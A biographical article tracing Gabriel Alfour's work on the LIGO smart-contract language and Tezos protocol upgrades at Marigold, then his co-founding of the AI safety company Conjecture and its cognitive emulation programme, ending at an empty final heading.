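# Gabriel Alfour: from Tezos and the LIGO language to Conjecture and AI safety

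## Early work in programming languages and the making of LIGO

Gabriel Alfour is an engineer and company founder who worked on the Tezos blockchain before he moved to AI safety. In June 2019 he announced the first public release of LIGO, a programming language for Tezos. By the company's account, he established Marigold, which tests and develops upgrades to Tezos, in November 2020. He was its chief executive and lead engineer when he appeared on TezTalks Radio's *Let's get Technical with Marigold*. He had long been interested in AI, and grew worried about it after trying GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to the biography in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), he then studied the subject and joined EleutherAI, an online open-source AI group, where he met Connor Leahy. In 2022 Alfour, Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, an AI safety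 company in London. Alfour also helped Andrea Miotti found ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, and he advises it. His AI safety work repeatedly refers to alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions, and to superintelligence (which he writes as "ASI"), meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work.

Little is on record about Alfour's training. ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour* and the Clearer Thinking biography both say he has a background in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can compute and how efficiently. Both also date his work on the programming language to straight after university, but neither gives his university, degree or year of graduation. They also don't name the consultancy he founded early on, which ControlAI calls a "software consultancy" and Clearer Thinking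 calls a "successful French crypto consultancy". Marigold is the obvious candidate, but that is a guess. Short biographies like these usually draw on information from their subject, so these details probably come from Alfour himself.

### Tezos and its contract language

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, each with its own copy. The computers add entries in blocks, each linked to the one before, and follow common rules to agree on the next block, so nobody has to trust a central bookkeeper. Tezos, which launched in 2018, is one such network. Anyone can run one of its computers, or nodes, and according to Tezos documentation no single person or organisation can control the whole network. Tezos uses proof of stake, in which participants earn the right to add blocks by depositing tokens. Participants can also vote to change the network's rules.

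A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain, runs when users call it, and can hold and move money. A buyer and seller who don't know each other might use one to hold the payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery. Running a contract is expensive, and the caller pays for the computation, which the network measures in units called gas. Mistakes are expensive too. LIGO's developers explained in an introduction from about early 2020 that a contract stays on Tezos forever and nobody can patch it. As an example of an avoidable exploit, they linked to a news story about the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that lost some $50 million to a hacker in 2016.

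Tezos executes its contracts in Michelson, a low-level language that works on a stack of values. Each instruction takes what it needs from the top of the stack and puts its result back on top. OpenTezos' *Tutorial* illustrates this with the sum ((2 + 3) × 6) + 7. The program pushes 2 and 3 onto the stack and adds them to get 5, pushes 6 and multiplies to get 30, then pushes 7 and adds to get 37, all without naming any of these numbers.

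According to LIGO's documentation, Michelson uses simple stack instructions because the network charges gas for each instruction in a contract, and simple instructions make the total easier to calculate. Stack code is also compact, because an instruction need not state where its inputs are. Michelson's designers originally expected people to write it by hand, since a compiler (a program that translates one language into another) would make gas costs harder to predict.

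Michelson turned out to be unpleasant to write by hand. The same documentation describes the lack of variables as perhaps the biggest challenge, because the programmer has to remember where in the pile every value lies. In most languages a programmer deducts a payment by writing something like `balance - payment`. In Michelson the instruction is just `SUB`, which subtracts the second value from the top one, whatever the two represent. If they are in the wrong order, the program still runs but gives the wrong answer. This is manageable in small contracts, but OpenTezos' *Introduction* points out that it becomes tedious in larger ones, not least because a programmer cannot split Michelson code across several files. Developers at the software company Serokell recall in *Lorentz* that they found Michelson inconvenient to write by hand once they needed contracts for production.

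### From Meta-Michelson to a public release

According to *Origin*, a short page in LIGO's documentation, LIGO began as a language for developing Marigold, which was then a Tezos project and not yet a company. The language was to run on top of Meta-Michelson, which LIGO's makers called a "hacky framework". After the Tezos community took an interest, the team decided to turn LIGO into a standalone language that would support Tezos directly. The page gives no dates and doesn't explain how Meta-Michelson worked.

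Before LIGO, the French company OCamlPro developed Liquidity, another language meant to spare people from writing Michelson. It released version 1.0 in March 2019. *Announcing Liquidity version 1.0* shows that programmers could already write Liquidity in two styles, one like OCaml and one like ReasonML, which looks more like JavaScript. Tezos programmers therefore had a choice of syntaxes before it became LIGO's best-known feature.

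LIGO launched publicly on 13 June 2019. In *Public Launch of LIGO*, Alfour (2019) presented it as a "statically typed high-level smart-contract language" that compiles to Michelson. In a statically typed language, the compiler checks what kind of value each part of a program handles, such as a number or a piece of text, before the program runs. At launch, users could write LIGO in PascaLIGO, a syntax modelled on the teaching language Pascal, or CameLIGO, a syntax modelled on OCaml. The post survives in copies of LIGO's code repository.

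Alfour was frank about the state of the software, though not very prominently. He announced a beta in the main text but conceded in a footnote that by the usual conventions it was a pre-alpha, adding, "But most people don't know the difference." Its pre-alpha status was an odd thing to leave to a footnote, since the language's programs hold money and cannot be corrected. Elsewhere in the post he said more directly that the team was fixing bugs daily and that some Michelson features were still missing, including iterators, which go through a collection item by item. He called the type system "very basic". It had no polymorphism, for instance, so a programmer who had written a function to reverse a list of numbers needed a second one to reverse a list of words.

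He planned three large projects to improve the core language:

- **A generic front end.** The team had written the code that reads and displays PascaLIGO and CameLIGO by hand, and would have to do the same for every further syntax. The plan was a system that takes a description of a syntax and generates the parser, the highlighter, some documentation and a translator to the other syntaxes. A prototype already existed.
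- **A "Super Type System".** This was to bring polymorphism, clearer error messages and better type inference, which lets the compiler work out types that the programmer has not spelled out. It would also track effects: whether a function can fail, for example, or which other contracts it may call.
- **Live cost estimates.** LIGO left out non-essential features that could make gas costs explode without warning. Alfour wanted to measure gas for every top-level definition in a program, partly by feeding it random inputs, so that developers could see the cost of a contract as they wrote it.

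The team was also preparing changes to Michelson itself, which would help every language that compiled to it, including LIGO's competitor SmartPy.

### The counter contract

The launch post included a sample contract written in both syntaxes. It stores a whole number and accepts two actions, `Increment` and `Decrement`, each with an amount.

Suppose the contract stores 5 and a user calls `Increment(3)`. In the CameLIGO version, the function `main` receives the action as `p` and the stored number as `s`. It checks whether `p` is an increment or a decrement. For an increment by `n`, it computes `s + n`, here 5 + 3 = 8. It then returns a pair containing a list of operations for the network to carry out next, such as payments, and the new storage, 8, which the network records. In this contract the list is always empty. Calling `Decrement(3)` would then bring the stored number back to 5.

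In Michelson, the same call looks roughly like this. The instructions come from a hand-written counter in LIGO's *What & Why*, with a few irrelevant ones left out.

| Instruction | What happens | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | The action and the storage arrive as one pair | (Increment 3, 5) |
| `UNPAIR` | The pair splits in two | Increment 3 · 5 |
| `IF_LEFT` | The program takes the branch for increments and unwraps the amount | 3 · 5 |
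| `ADD` | The top two numbers give way to their sum | 8 |
| `NIL operation` | An empty list of operations goes on top | empty list · 8 |
| `PAIR` | The top two values become one pair | (empty list, 8) |

The order of the two numbers doesn't matter for addition, but it does for decrementing. With 3 on top of 5, `SUB` alone would compute 3 − 5 and store −2. To get 2, the programmer has to put a `SWAP` first, which exchanges the top two values. Without it the program would still pass every type check, because −2 and 2 are both integers. A LIGO programmer writes `s - n`. They could also get that order wrong, but anyone reading the line can see which number is being subtracted from which.

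Type checking catches many errors. It rejects `Increment("three")` because the contract expects a number, and it rejects a version of the contract in which one branch returns a number and the other returns text. After LIGO's compiler has finished, the network runs its own check and rejects any contract whose Michelson does not pass. The formal specification, Tezos' *Michelson*, states that, as a result, no contract can fail because an instruction encounters a stack of unexpected length or contents. A call can still fail if it runs out of gas or the contract deliberately stops it, and the network then undoes all the call's changes.

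LIGO made contracts much easier to read, but programmers could still leave out important checks, because no type checker can determine what a program is meant to do. `Decrement(10)` on a counter of 5 stores −5, which is fine for a counter but a serious error if the number is someone's balance. Anyone can call the contract, too, since it doesn't check who the caller is. In Alfour's sample the amount can be any integer, so `Increment(-3)` is a valid call that takes the counter from 5 down to 2. The hand-written Michelson counter accepts only natural numbers there and would reject −3. It also starts by rejecting any call that sends money. The LIGO version shown beside it in the documentation lacks this check, a difference noted in a footnote.

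### What became of the roadmap

The next syntax on Alfour's list, ReasonLIGO, appeared beside the original two in LIGO's introduction by about early 2020. LIGO's developers later wrote in a change request that few people seemed to use it, that it had no apparent advantage over CameLIGO and the newer JsLIGO, and that they wanted to work on other parts of the compiler. A later change removed it from the compiler, the editor tools and the website. PascaLIGO was also deprecated, which "orphaned some important code bases", according to a further LIGO change request that proposed automatic translation into JsLIGO.

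Today LIGO's website offers JsLIGO, for people who know JavaScript or TypeScript, and CameLIGO, the only one of the two launch syntaxes still offered. The removal of the other is some evidence that the generic front end fell short of its purpose, which was to make syntaxes easy to add. If extra syntaxes had taken little work, the team would have had less reason to drop one to save effort. The website's introduction does not mention a generic front end. One of the front end's intended products does exist in some form, since LIGO's guide to version 1.0 covers commands that translate a contract from one syntax to another.

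The type system fared better. LIGO's *Parameteric types* documents polymorphic functions, so one function can now reverse a list of anything. Michelson has no polymorphic functions, so the compiler produces a separate copy for each type the program uses. Alistair O'Brien later proposed replacing the whole type checker with one built on a published "bidirectional" method, which works out some types from the code and checks others against what the context requires. One aim, according to the LIGO change request, was to reduce the number of types that programmers must write out. The effect system and the live gas estimates are harder to trace. The website's introduction mentions neither, though it does list optimised output, a test framework that simulates Tezos, and mutation testing, which plants small errors in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Omission from an introductory page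 is weak evidence that the two features were never built, and somebody may have built part of either.

Alfour's sample counter routed every action through a single `main` function, a design LIGO's developers have discouraged since version 1.0. The counter on LIGO's home page now has separate functions for incrementing, decrementing and resetting, each marked as an entrypoint that users can call. Tezos' *Languages* lists LIGO first among three high-level options, ahead of SmartPy and of Archetype, which is no longer in active development.

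### Who made LIGO

LIGO was a group effort, although both of Alfour's biographies credit him with having "developed" a new programming language, which could suggest that he did it alone. In his launch post, he attributed the core language to The Marigold Project, with help from George Dupéron and Christian Rinderknecht of Nomadic Labs, a company that develops the Tezos protocol. Stove Labs handled the documentation, the infrastructure and a testing tool named Granary, and Brice Aldrich handled syntax highlighting. LIGO now has 78 contributors, according to its home page.

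The post does not list the members of The Marigold Project or their contributions, so it is unclear how much of the core language was Alfour's own work. It seems safe to assume that he had a leading part, since he signed the announcement and set out the technical plans. In the run-up to Delphi, the seventh version of the Tezos protocol, TezTalks Radio also invited him on as a "Tezos core developer" to talk about LIGO. But the language did not depend on him for long. The Big Whale's *Marigold*, a company profile last updated in December 2023, more than a year after Alfour co-founded Conjecture, still lists maintaining and developing LIGO among the firm's main activities.

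## Marigold and the development of the Tezos protocol

Alfour established the company Marigold in November 2020. It kept the name of the earlier project behind LIGO, but it is unclear how many people from the project joined the company. Alfour was already working on Tezos itself by then. A TezTalks Radio episode introduced him as a core developer before the Delphi upgrade went live on 12 November 2020, and the episode's description doesn't mention Marigold.

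Marigold describes itself as a fully remote company with a flat organisation. It specialises in functional programming, a style of building software mainly from functions that turn inputs into results without altering other data. This suited its work on Tezos, whose protocol is written in OCaml, a functional language. Besides protocol work, the company built applications such as Batcher, an exchange that collects orders and settles them together, and TzSafe, a wallet that pays out only after enough of its owners approve. In December 2023, The Big Whale listed Marigold as having between 11 and 50 staff and recorded no outside investment.

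Some of Marigold's money came from grants. The Tezos Foundation's *Biannual Update* (2022) lists it among seven core development teams that the Swiss foundation was funding. Since September 2021, the foundation had approved $9.3 million for 24 recipients to support research, education and core development. The same list gives Marigold's legal name as Accélérateur de Blockchain SAS, a French company.

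That detail makes it more likely that Marigold is the "successful French crypto consultancy" in Alfour's later biography. The Big Whale also mentions that the firm was expanding its "advisor activity", helping projects get started on Tezos. Still, "consultancy" is an odd description of a company that mostly developed a blockchain protocol, and Alfour may have founded another firm before Marigold.

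### How Tezos changes its own rules

On most blockchains, a rule change takes effect when the people running the computers install new software. If some of them refuse, the network can split into two incompatible versions, known as a fork. Tezos instead decides rule changes by vote. Its backers argue that this makes forks less likely, according to Fortune (2023).

Bakers, the participants who add blocks, vote on new protocols. A development team publishes the code of a new protocol, and a baker submits its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code that identifies the exact version up for a vote. During the proposal period, bakers vote for the proposals they like. The leading proposal goes on to an exploration period, in which it needs an 80% supermajority. If it passes, bakers vote once more in a promotion period. If it passes again, they have some time to prepare before the network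 switches to the new rules at a set block.

A proposal can reach the exploration period with little support. According to Tezos' *History of amendments*, Brest A won 0.35% of the votes in the proposal period in June 2019 and advanced because it had no competitor. It failed in the exploration period, where 0.26% of the votes were in favour.

### Ithaca

Marigold was one of eight teams that proposed Ithaca, the ninth Tezos upgrade, in December 2021. TezTalks Radio interviewed Alfour as Marigold's "CEO and Lead Engineer" while Ithaca was the latest proposal, so probably around the turn of the year.

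Ithaca's main change was Tenderbake, a new method for agreeing on the next block. A block becomes final once two more have followed it, which normally takes a minute, according to Nomadic Labs' *Ithaca 2, the latest Tezos upgrade, is LIVE!* (2022). But the chain can only advance while validators holding two thirds of the stake take part, as the teams acknowledged in *Announcing Tezos' 9th protocol upgrade proposal "Ithaca"* (2021). Ithaca also lowered the minimum stake for a validator from 8,000 tez (the network's token) to 6,000.

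Bakers rejected the first version. The teams resubmitted the proposal in January 2022, and Ithaca 2 went live on 1 April.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Marigold's work. The joint announcements list the teams without specifying what each one contributed, and the Tezos Foundation records only that Marigold worked on Ithaca and its predecessor, Hangzhou, "in collaboration with other teams". The Foundation describes Marigold's specialities as performance, concurrency, maintenance of the codebase and Layer 2 (systems that run alongside the main chain to reduce its load). Nomadic Labs, which had been publishing articles about Tenderbake since February 2021, probably contributed more to it than Marigold did.

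### Why blockchains are slow

Tenderbake made transactions final sooner, but it did little to increase throughput, the number of transactions the network can process per second. Every node on a conventional blockchain repeats every transaction to check it, so adding nodes makes the network harder to corrupt without increasing throughput.

In *Get ready to roll. Tezos is scaling* (2022), Nomadic Labs compared ways to scale the blockchain. Developers could require more powerful computers, but then fewer people could afford to take part, and the chain's security depends on an honest majority of participants. Sharding, which splits the work among groups of nodes, keeps participation cheap, but it is complex, and communication between the groups causes delays.

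The teams chose optimistic rollups as the near-term solution. A rollup executes transactions outside the main blockchain and posts a summary to it. Nomadic Labs expected rollups to increase throughput 10- to 100-fold at first, and named Marigold among the seven teams building them.

### An optimistic rollup, step by step

Suppose Ana has 100 tez in a rollup and Ben has none. Ana sends Ben eight payments of 5 tez each. Afterwards she should have 60 tez and Ben 40.

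The payments first go into an inbox on the main chain, where nodes store them without processing them. Rollup operators, who run separate and often more powerful computers, read the inbox, process the payments and work out the new balances. Every 60 blocks, at least one operator must post a commitment, a hash of the resulting state. According to Tezos' *Smart Rollups*, which documents the current system, the operator must also deposit 10,000 tez.

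If the operator colludes with Ben and processes the sixth payment as 50 tez instead of 5, its commitment will represent a state in which Ana has 15 tez and Ben has 85. The system is "optimistic" because the main chain accepts this claim unless somebody disputes it. Anyone can run a rollup node, read the same inbox and repeat the calculation. A challenger who does so finds that Ana should have 60 tez and Ben 40, and posts a rival commitment with a deposit of the same size.

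The main chain could settle the dispute by processing all eight payments itself, but that would defeat the purpose of the rollup. Instead, the two sides search for the first point at which their calculations differ. In the simplest kind of search, they halve the range each time:

| Balances compared after | Challenger (Ana, Ben) | Operator (Ana, Ben) | Where the error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 4 | 80, 20 | 80, 20 | Payments 5 to 8 |
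| Payment 6 | 70, 30 | 25, 75 | Payment 5 or 6 |
| Payment 5 | 75, 25 | 75, 25 | Payment 6 |

Both sides agree that Ana had 75 tez and Ben 25 before the sixth payment. The main chain carries out that one payment, gets 70 and 30, and rejects the operator's commitment. The operator loses the whole 10,000 tez. The protocol destroys half and adds the other half to the stake behind the correct commitment.

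In practice the disputed step is much smaller than a payment, because it is a single elementary operation of the virtual machine, the simulated computer that runs the rollup's program. But each comparison halves the part of the calculation in dispute, so a calculation of a million steps would need only about twenty comparisons.

One honest node is enough to defeat a false commitment, however many dishonest ones there are, but it needs to see the transactions. *Optimistic Rollups*, a guide to the Ethereum version, stresses that challengers cannot prove fraud without the underlying data, which is why rollups put it on the main chain. The honest node also has to get its challenge onto the main chain, so a majority of bakers could let a false claim through by censoring challenges. Somebody must also be willing to put up the deposit.

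This security slows withdrawals. Users can transact inside the rollup without extra delay, but to move money back to the main chain they have to wait until nobody can dispute the commitment any more. The Tezos documentation gives a window of 120,960 blocks, or two weeks at ten seconds per block. Nomadic Labs was also exploring zero-knowledge rollups, which avoid the wait by attaching a cryptographic proof that the result is correct. In 2022 such proofs took far too much computing power to generate, especially for smart contracts.

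### Kathmandu and Alfour's interview

The first Tezos rollups arrived with the tenth upgrade, Jakarta, which Marigold also co-signed. They could transfer assets but not run smart contracts. Even this simpler design had two critical bugs, which the teams fixed in a revised proposal, according to an update to *Announcing Tezos' 10th protocol upgrade proposal "Jakarta"* (2022). Jakarta went live at the end of June.

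Kathmandu, the eleventh upgrade, followed in September. Its developers had built rollups that could run any kind of program, but enabled them only on test networks. In *From Jakarta to Kathmandu non-stop* (2022), Marigold and the other teams explained that application developers needed more time to try large new features, and that the teams wanted to find bugs before a vote fixed the code. This was sensible given what had just happened with Jakarta.

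Several smaller changes did reach the main network:

- Smart contracts could now cheaply send out notices that outside applications could react to.
- Developers began to separate checking whether a transaction is valid from carrying it out, so that blocks could spread through the network faster.
- The protocol gained a better source of randomness for deciding who may add blocks. It uses a calculation that is slow to perform but quick to check, which makes the outcome harder to manipulate.

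Nomadic Labs' *Kathmandu is live* (2022) credits the upgrade jointly to eight teams, including Marigold, and an anonymous contributor known as G.-B. Fefe. Only Fefe's part is easy to identify. Fefe contributed a mechanism for upgrading a permanent test network, and the proposal included an invoice of 3,000 tez for this work.

Alfour discussed the proposed Kathmandu upgrade in July 2022 with *The Baking Sheet*, the weekly newsletter of the community organisation Tezos Commons. Tezos Spotlight's notice about the interview, *Dive Into New 'Kathmandu' Tezos Upgrade Proposal with Gabriel Alfour of Marigold*, calls him "lead developer". According to the notice, he explained why rollups that run smart contracts mattered so much for performance, why he was excited about support for WebAssembly, and how rollups and sharding could together greatly increase the number of transactions per second. The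 notice doesn't give his reasoning or any figures from him.

Marigold's plans with the other teams involved WebAssembly, a low-level format into which compilers can translate many common languages, including Rust and C++. With it, developers could write programs for a rollup without learning Michelson or a specialized language such as LIGO. Alfour welcomed the technology, although it would make his own language less necessary.

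Rollups take computation off the main chain, but the data for every transaction still has to fit into the main chain's blocks. Sharding was meant to remove this bottleneck by spreading the data among the bakers, so that no node had to store all of it. Nomadic Labs, which was helping to build the system, estimated in March 2022 that rollups and sharding together could raise throughput 1,000 to 10,000 times. Rollups that could run programs did not reach the main network until the Mumbai upgrade in March 2023, and the system for spreading data was still on a test network in January 2024.

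Marigold also tried a different approach to scaling, releasing a test version of Deku-C, a sidechain (a separate blockchain with a bridge to Tezos). According to Tezos Spotlight's *Deku-C on Ghostnet*, the company's engineers made Deku-C fast by keeping data in memory and spreading cryptographic work over several processor cores. They also wrote a compiler from Michelson to WebAssembly so that LIGO contracts could run there. A sidechain gives its designers more freedom than a rollup does, but users have to trust its own validators, because the main chain does not settle disputes about its transactions.

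### What became of the company

There seems to be no public record of when Alfour stopped working at Marigold day to day. The July 2022 interview is the last dated evidence of his work there. It came three months after the public announcement of Conjecture, so the two jobs overlapped for at least that long. His title had changed from chief executive and lead engineer to lead developer. He may have handed over the management by then, but newsletters are often imprecise about titles, so I wouldn't read much into the change.

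Marigold continued to operate for some time after Alfour's involvement ended. In 2023 its staff were building tools for rollups and a dungeon game meant to show other developers what rollups could do, according to the company's working notes. The latest dated entry in those notes is from June of that year. In December 2023 the company was still hiring, though "just enough to operate", in The Big Whale's words. The code of TzSafe's contracts was last changed on 3 April 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

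Only Nomadic Labs, TriliTech and Functori signed *Announcing Tallinn, Tezos' 20th Protocol Upgrade Proposal* (2025) and *Announcing Ushuaia, Tezos' 21st Protocol Upgrade Proposal* (2026). Marigold has evidently left the group that writes Tezos upgrades, and it may have stopped operating altogether. There is no record of whether it closed, merged with another team or ran out of grants.

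## Joining AI safety and co-founding Conjecture

Alfour turned to AI safety while Marigold was still a young company. He told Clearer Thinking in July 2025 that he was worried about technological acceleration even before AI, and that, unlike many people who worry about human extinction, he "didn't come at it from the AI perspective". He expected AI to speed up progress further, according to the biography that accompanies the interview, and he grew more alarmed after trying GPT-3.

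The biography gives no dates for any of this before 2022, but other dates narrow it down. EleutherAI started in July 2020, and Conjecture's founders said in April 2022 that their company had been "in the making" for close to a year. If Alfour was part of the plan from the beginning, he must have tried GPT-3, studied AI and met Leahy by about mid-2021. He was setting up and running Marigold for much of that time.

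### EleutherAI

Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI on the chat service Discord to build an open version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not released for download. The group published a large training dataset, The Pile, in December 2020, and then a series of language models. The largest of these in Leahy's time, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

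Leahy argued that open models would help alignment, because researchers outside the big companies needed access to a model to study such systems. Critics replied that everyone else got access too, including people who only wanted more powerful AI. Alfour's part in this work is unclear, since his biography doesn't describe what he did in the group.

### A company with investors

Leahy, Black and Alfour announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022. A critical 2023 review of the company dates its founding to late 2021, when it had four employees.

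Conjecture (2022) named seven investors in its announcement. They included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. Another was Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos. Conjecture didn't say in the announcement how he came to invest. The company raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors.

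The founders believed a for-profit company that sold products could raise money quickly and still give its researchers freedom. The more investors it attracted, the easier it would be to choose ones who supported its mission. The founders also kept complete control of the company.

This plan had an obvious weakness. Investors expect a return, and an AI company can often earn one by making AI more powerful, which was what Conjecture wanted to avoid. Readers raised the problem that same weekend, when the company took questions on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The team gave several answers:

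- Charitable funders attached more conditions than venture capitalists did. They were also generally unwilling to give an unproven team the eight-figure sum it was looking for.
- Separate teams would build the products, as online software running on Conjecture's own models, so researchers would not have to stop their work.
- Existing AI was already good enough for a great many new products, so the company could make money without pushing the frontier.

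One questioner pointed out that Conjecture's website described it as an artificial general intelligence company. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The team called that wording "overzealous" and promised to change it. It also admitted that it knew of no easy way to prove to other AI companies that it wasn't racing them. Within five years, it wanted to be able to turn a billion dollars into many small research teams working in parallel.

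Most of these answers use "we", so they show the company's position more than Alfour's own. The announcement calls him a founder but gives no title or duties. His name appears mainly on writing about strategy. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of posts about the company, lists him as a co-author of the company's eight-month retrospective and, with Andrea Miotti, of *AGI in sight*. In December 2022 he represented Conjecture in a written discussion with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, part of a series on where alignment researchers disagreed. He was still working at Marigold for at least the first few months of Conjecture.

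### The first research programme

Conjecture expected modern machine learning to produce the first AGI fairly soon, so its researchers focused on large language models and began with three lines of research.

One of Conjecture's ideas was to treat a model like GPT-3 as a simulator and the characters it writes as "simulacra". GPT-3 has learned to continue text. If the text begins as a letter from a ruthless general, the model writes as a ruthless general would, and if it begins as a nursery rhyme, the model continues the rhyme. The general may pursue goals even if the simulator has none. This matters for safety because studying how one character behaves may reveal little about what the same model will do with a different prompt.

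The second direction was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the computations inside a neural network do. For example, researchers might find where a model stores a fact and edit that fact, or train another model to label the network's parts. Conjecture wanted methods that would work on models with many billions of parameters, where people cannot inspect every part by hand.

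The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, which included looking for ideas the field had abandoned too early. Adam Shimi, an early employee, also ran an incubator called Refine for people who wanted to develop their own research agendas. Refine seems to have fallen short of that aim, judging by Shimi's retrospective.

Conjecture kept its research private unless an internal review approved publication, because it feared some results could help others build dangerous AI. This was a sharp change for its founders, most of whom came from EleutherAI, which had given its models away. The policy also made the company harder for outsiders to judge, which mattered more after it replaced its first programme.

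### Cognitive emulation

By late 2022 Conjecture was moving to a new programme, cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Leahy and Alfour described it in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. They took no credit for inventing its ideas and named several people and groups with similar ones, including Christiano and the research organisation Ought.

The proposal was to build bounded systems, meaning systems whose developers can predict the limits of what they can do and keep those limits within the range of human ability. Developers of large language models cannot do this. They can predict fairly well that a bigger model will be better at predicting text, but not which new abilities it will have. Leahy and Alfour noted that people discovered many of GPT-3's capabilities only long after its release. A model could therefore become dangerous before anyone noticed.

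They used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. AI companies usually make their systems more capable by adding Magic, which they do by training larger networks with more computing power. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and to record where it remained. The post compares this with the programming language Rust, which normally prevents a program from misusing the computer's memory. Programmers must mark code `unsafe` to switch off some of that protection, so a reviewer knows where to look. The comparison probably came easily to Alfour, who had built a language for programs that hold money.

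The systems were to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The developers did not have to copy a brain and could use neural networks, ordinary code or both, as long as the system reasoned in steps a person might take and did nothing unexplained in the background.

Suppose a firm needs 400 parts and has received two offers by email. The first supplier charges €12 per part with free delivery, which comes to €4,800. The second charges €11 per part plus €600 for delivery, which comes to €5,000. Somebody pastes both emails into a large language model, and it answers that the second offer is cheaper. It may have left out the delivery charge or made an arithmetic error. It can give an explanation if asked, but that explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer.

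A system of the kind Conjecture had in mind would split up the job. A small language model, trained only for this task, copies the price, quantity and delivery charge from each email into a table. Ordinary code calculates the totals and picks the lower one, and an employee approves the result. If the model misses the delivery charge, the code calculates €4,400 for the second offer and picks the wrong supplier. But the employee can see a zero in the delivery column, check the email and enter €600, which raises the total to €5,000. The step that reads the emails still involves Magic, but people know where it is, and it can do no more than put wrong entries in a table. The system can't place an order on its own because it has no component for doing so.

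Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes much the same design for a general audience. Developers would build libraries of such components, each about as capable as a person at its task, and keep a human in the loop. They would avoid building autonomous agents, relying on a single large model for everything, and simply making models larger.

Leahy and Alfour's broader reason for staying near human ability was that societies have long experience of managing humans. Laws and workplace rules rely on the fact that nobody can do a thousand years of work overnight. An AI would fit into existing institutions if it stayed within human limits, but might not otherwise. Under the test they proposed, it should be possible to replace the people in any scheme with CoEms without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

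They did not present cognitive emulation as a full solution to alignment, and they acknowledged that a malicious user could still do great harm with such a system. They hoped to use bounded systems to speed up research on aligning superintelligence before anyone built it.

### Could it have worked?

The programme depends largely on whether human reasoning can be broken into steps that developers can write down. This is possible for comparing two offers but may not be for recognising a promising research idea, and Leahy and Alfour conceded that a lot of human intuition counts as Magic too. Alfour also co-wrote a post titled *Human decision processes are not well factored*, which LessWrong lists among Conjecture's work. If the title is right, it counts against a programme that relied on factoring human reasoning into parts. Developers could fill the gaps with larger neural networks, but each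 one would bring back some of the opacity they were trying to remove.

A system that can do everything a person can would probably also surpass people, because software can run faster than a brain and its owner can make many copies. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy discussed the proposal, including whether anyone could build a system as intelligent as a human but no smarter. Limits on each component don't automatically limit what thousands of them can do together, which may be why Conjecture ruled out swarms of agents and insisted on human supervision.

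Leahy and Alfour accepted that cognitive emulation was a slower path to AGI. They gave the example of chess, where DeepMind's AlphaZero was far stronger than IBM's Deep Blue and in some ways simpler, although Deep Blue had taken much more specialised human work. A company that builds by hand therefore risks losing to one that trains a bigger network. Even a safe design would do little good if nobody chose it, so cognitive emulation needed either customers who would pay extra for reliability or governments that would restrain the competition.

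Outsiders could not settle these questions because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build powerful AI. That position is consistent, but it left readers with a list of desirable properties and very little evidence that anyone could achieve them together. Several commenters on the post asked for a concrete research plan.

### Products and later publications

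Conjecture's best-documented product was Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool released in early 2023. It competed with several established services and had no obvious connection to cognitive emulation. Critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products by then.

The company also published a survey of its employees on when AGI might arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called "Cognitive Software". The programme had by then lasted almost two years in some form, but Conjecture doesn't seem to have released a general system that met its original definition.

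### The 2023 review

Two anonymous critics posted a long review of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. The critics judged most of the company's public research to be of low quality, and thought that all of it combined would not have met the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper. They complained that posts left assumptions unstated and presented evidence selectively, and that Conjecture had published no peer-reviewed articles. They found cognitive emulation hard to assess, but thought it looked extremely difficult.

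The critics also thought Conjecture had grown too fast, from four employees to at least 22, under leaders with little experience of alignment research. They considered Alfour the leader with "the most relevant technical and scaling experience" because he had been chief executive of Marigold, which they said had more than 30 staff.

The compliment was limited, because Alfour had shown that he could run a company of engineers, but the critics' main complaint was about research. They also argued that alignment research is harder to scale than an ordinary start-up, because it takes much longer to find out whether an idea is good. At Marigold, a test network could reveal a bug in a rollup within weeks, while alignment researchers had no comparable test for whether their methods would work on a superintelligence.

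Much of the review was about Leahy. The critics questioned his trustworthiness and claimed that he and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to funders and governments. They relied partly on confidential sources, so readers could not check the most serious accusations. They recommended that people work at most other AI safety organisations rather than Conjecture, and that funders not support it until it had addressed the critics' concerns.

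Conjecture's executives replied jointly, without signing individually, and called the review a "hit piece". They objected that it criticised outdated strategies, did not give a balanced picture of Leahy, and drew mostly on confidential discussions with grant-makers from August 2022. The critics denied the last point and said that over 90% of the review rested on public information and their own impressions. The executives agreed, however, that their research output had been weak, and pointed out that they had already said so publicly.

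One commenter defended the company, arguing that it was deliberately publishing preliminary results while it searched for a promising direction, and that it was unfair to hold such posts to the standard of conference papers. This is a reasonable defence of any single post, but a weaker one of the whole programme. An occasional success can justify many failed experiments, but Conjecture had by then dropped its first agenda without a clear success. The same commenter later accepted that the critics' advice against working there was appropriate, though badly worded.

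The dispute was partly about strategy. The executives argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were driving the race towards superintelligence, and that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence. If they were right, a small company's research mattered less than what governments did. Leahy and Alfour both later put much of their effort into policy.

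### Conjecture and its founders in 2026

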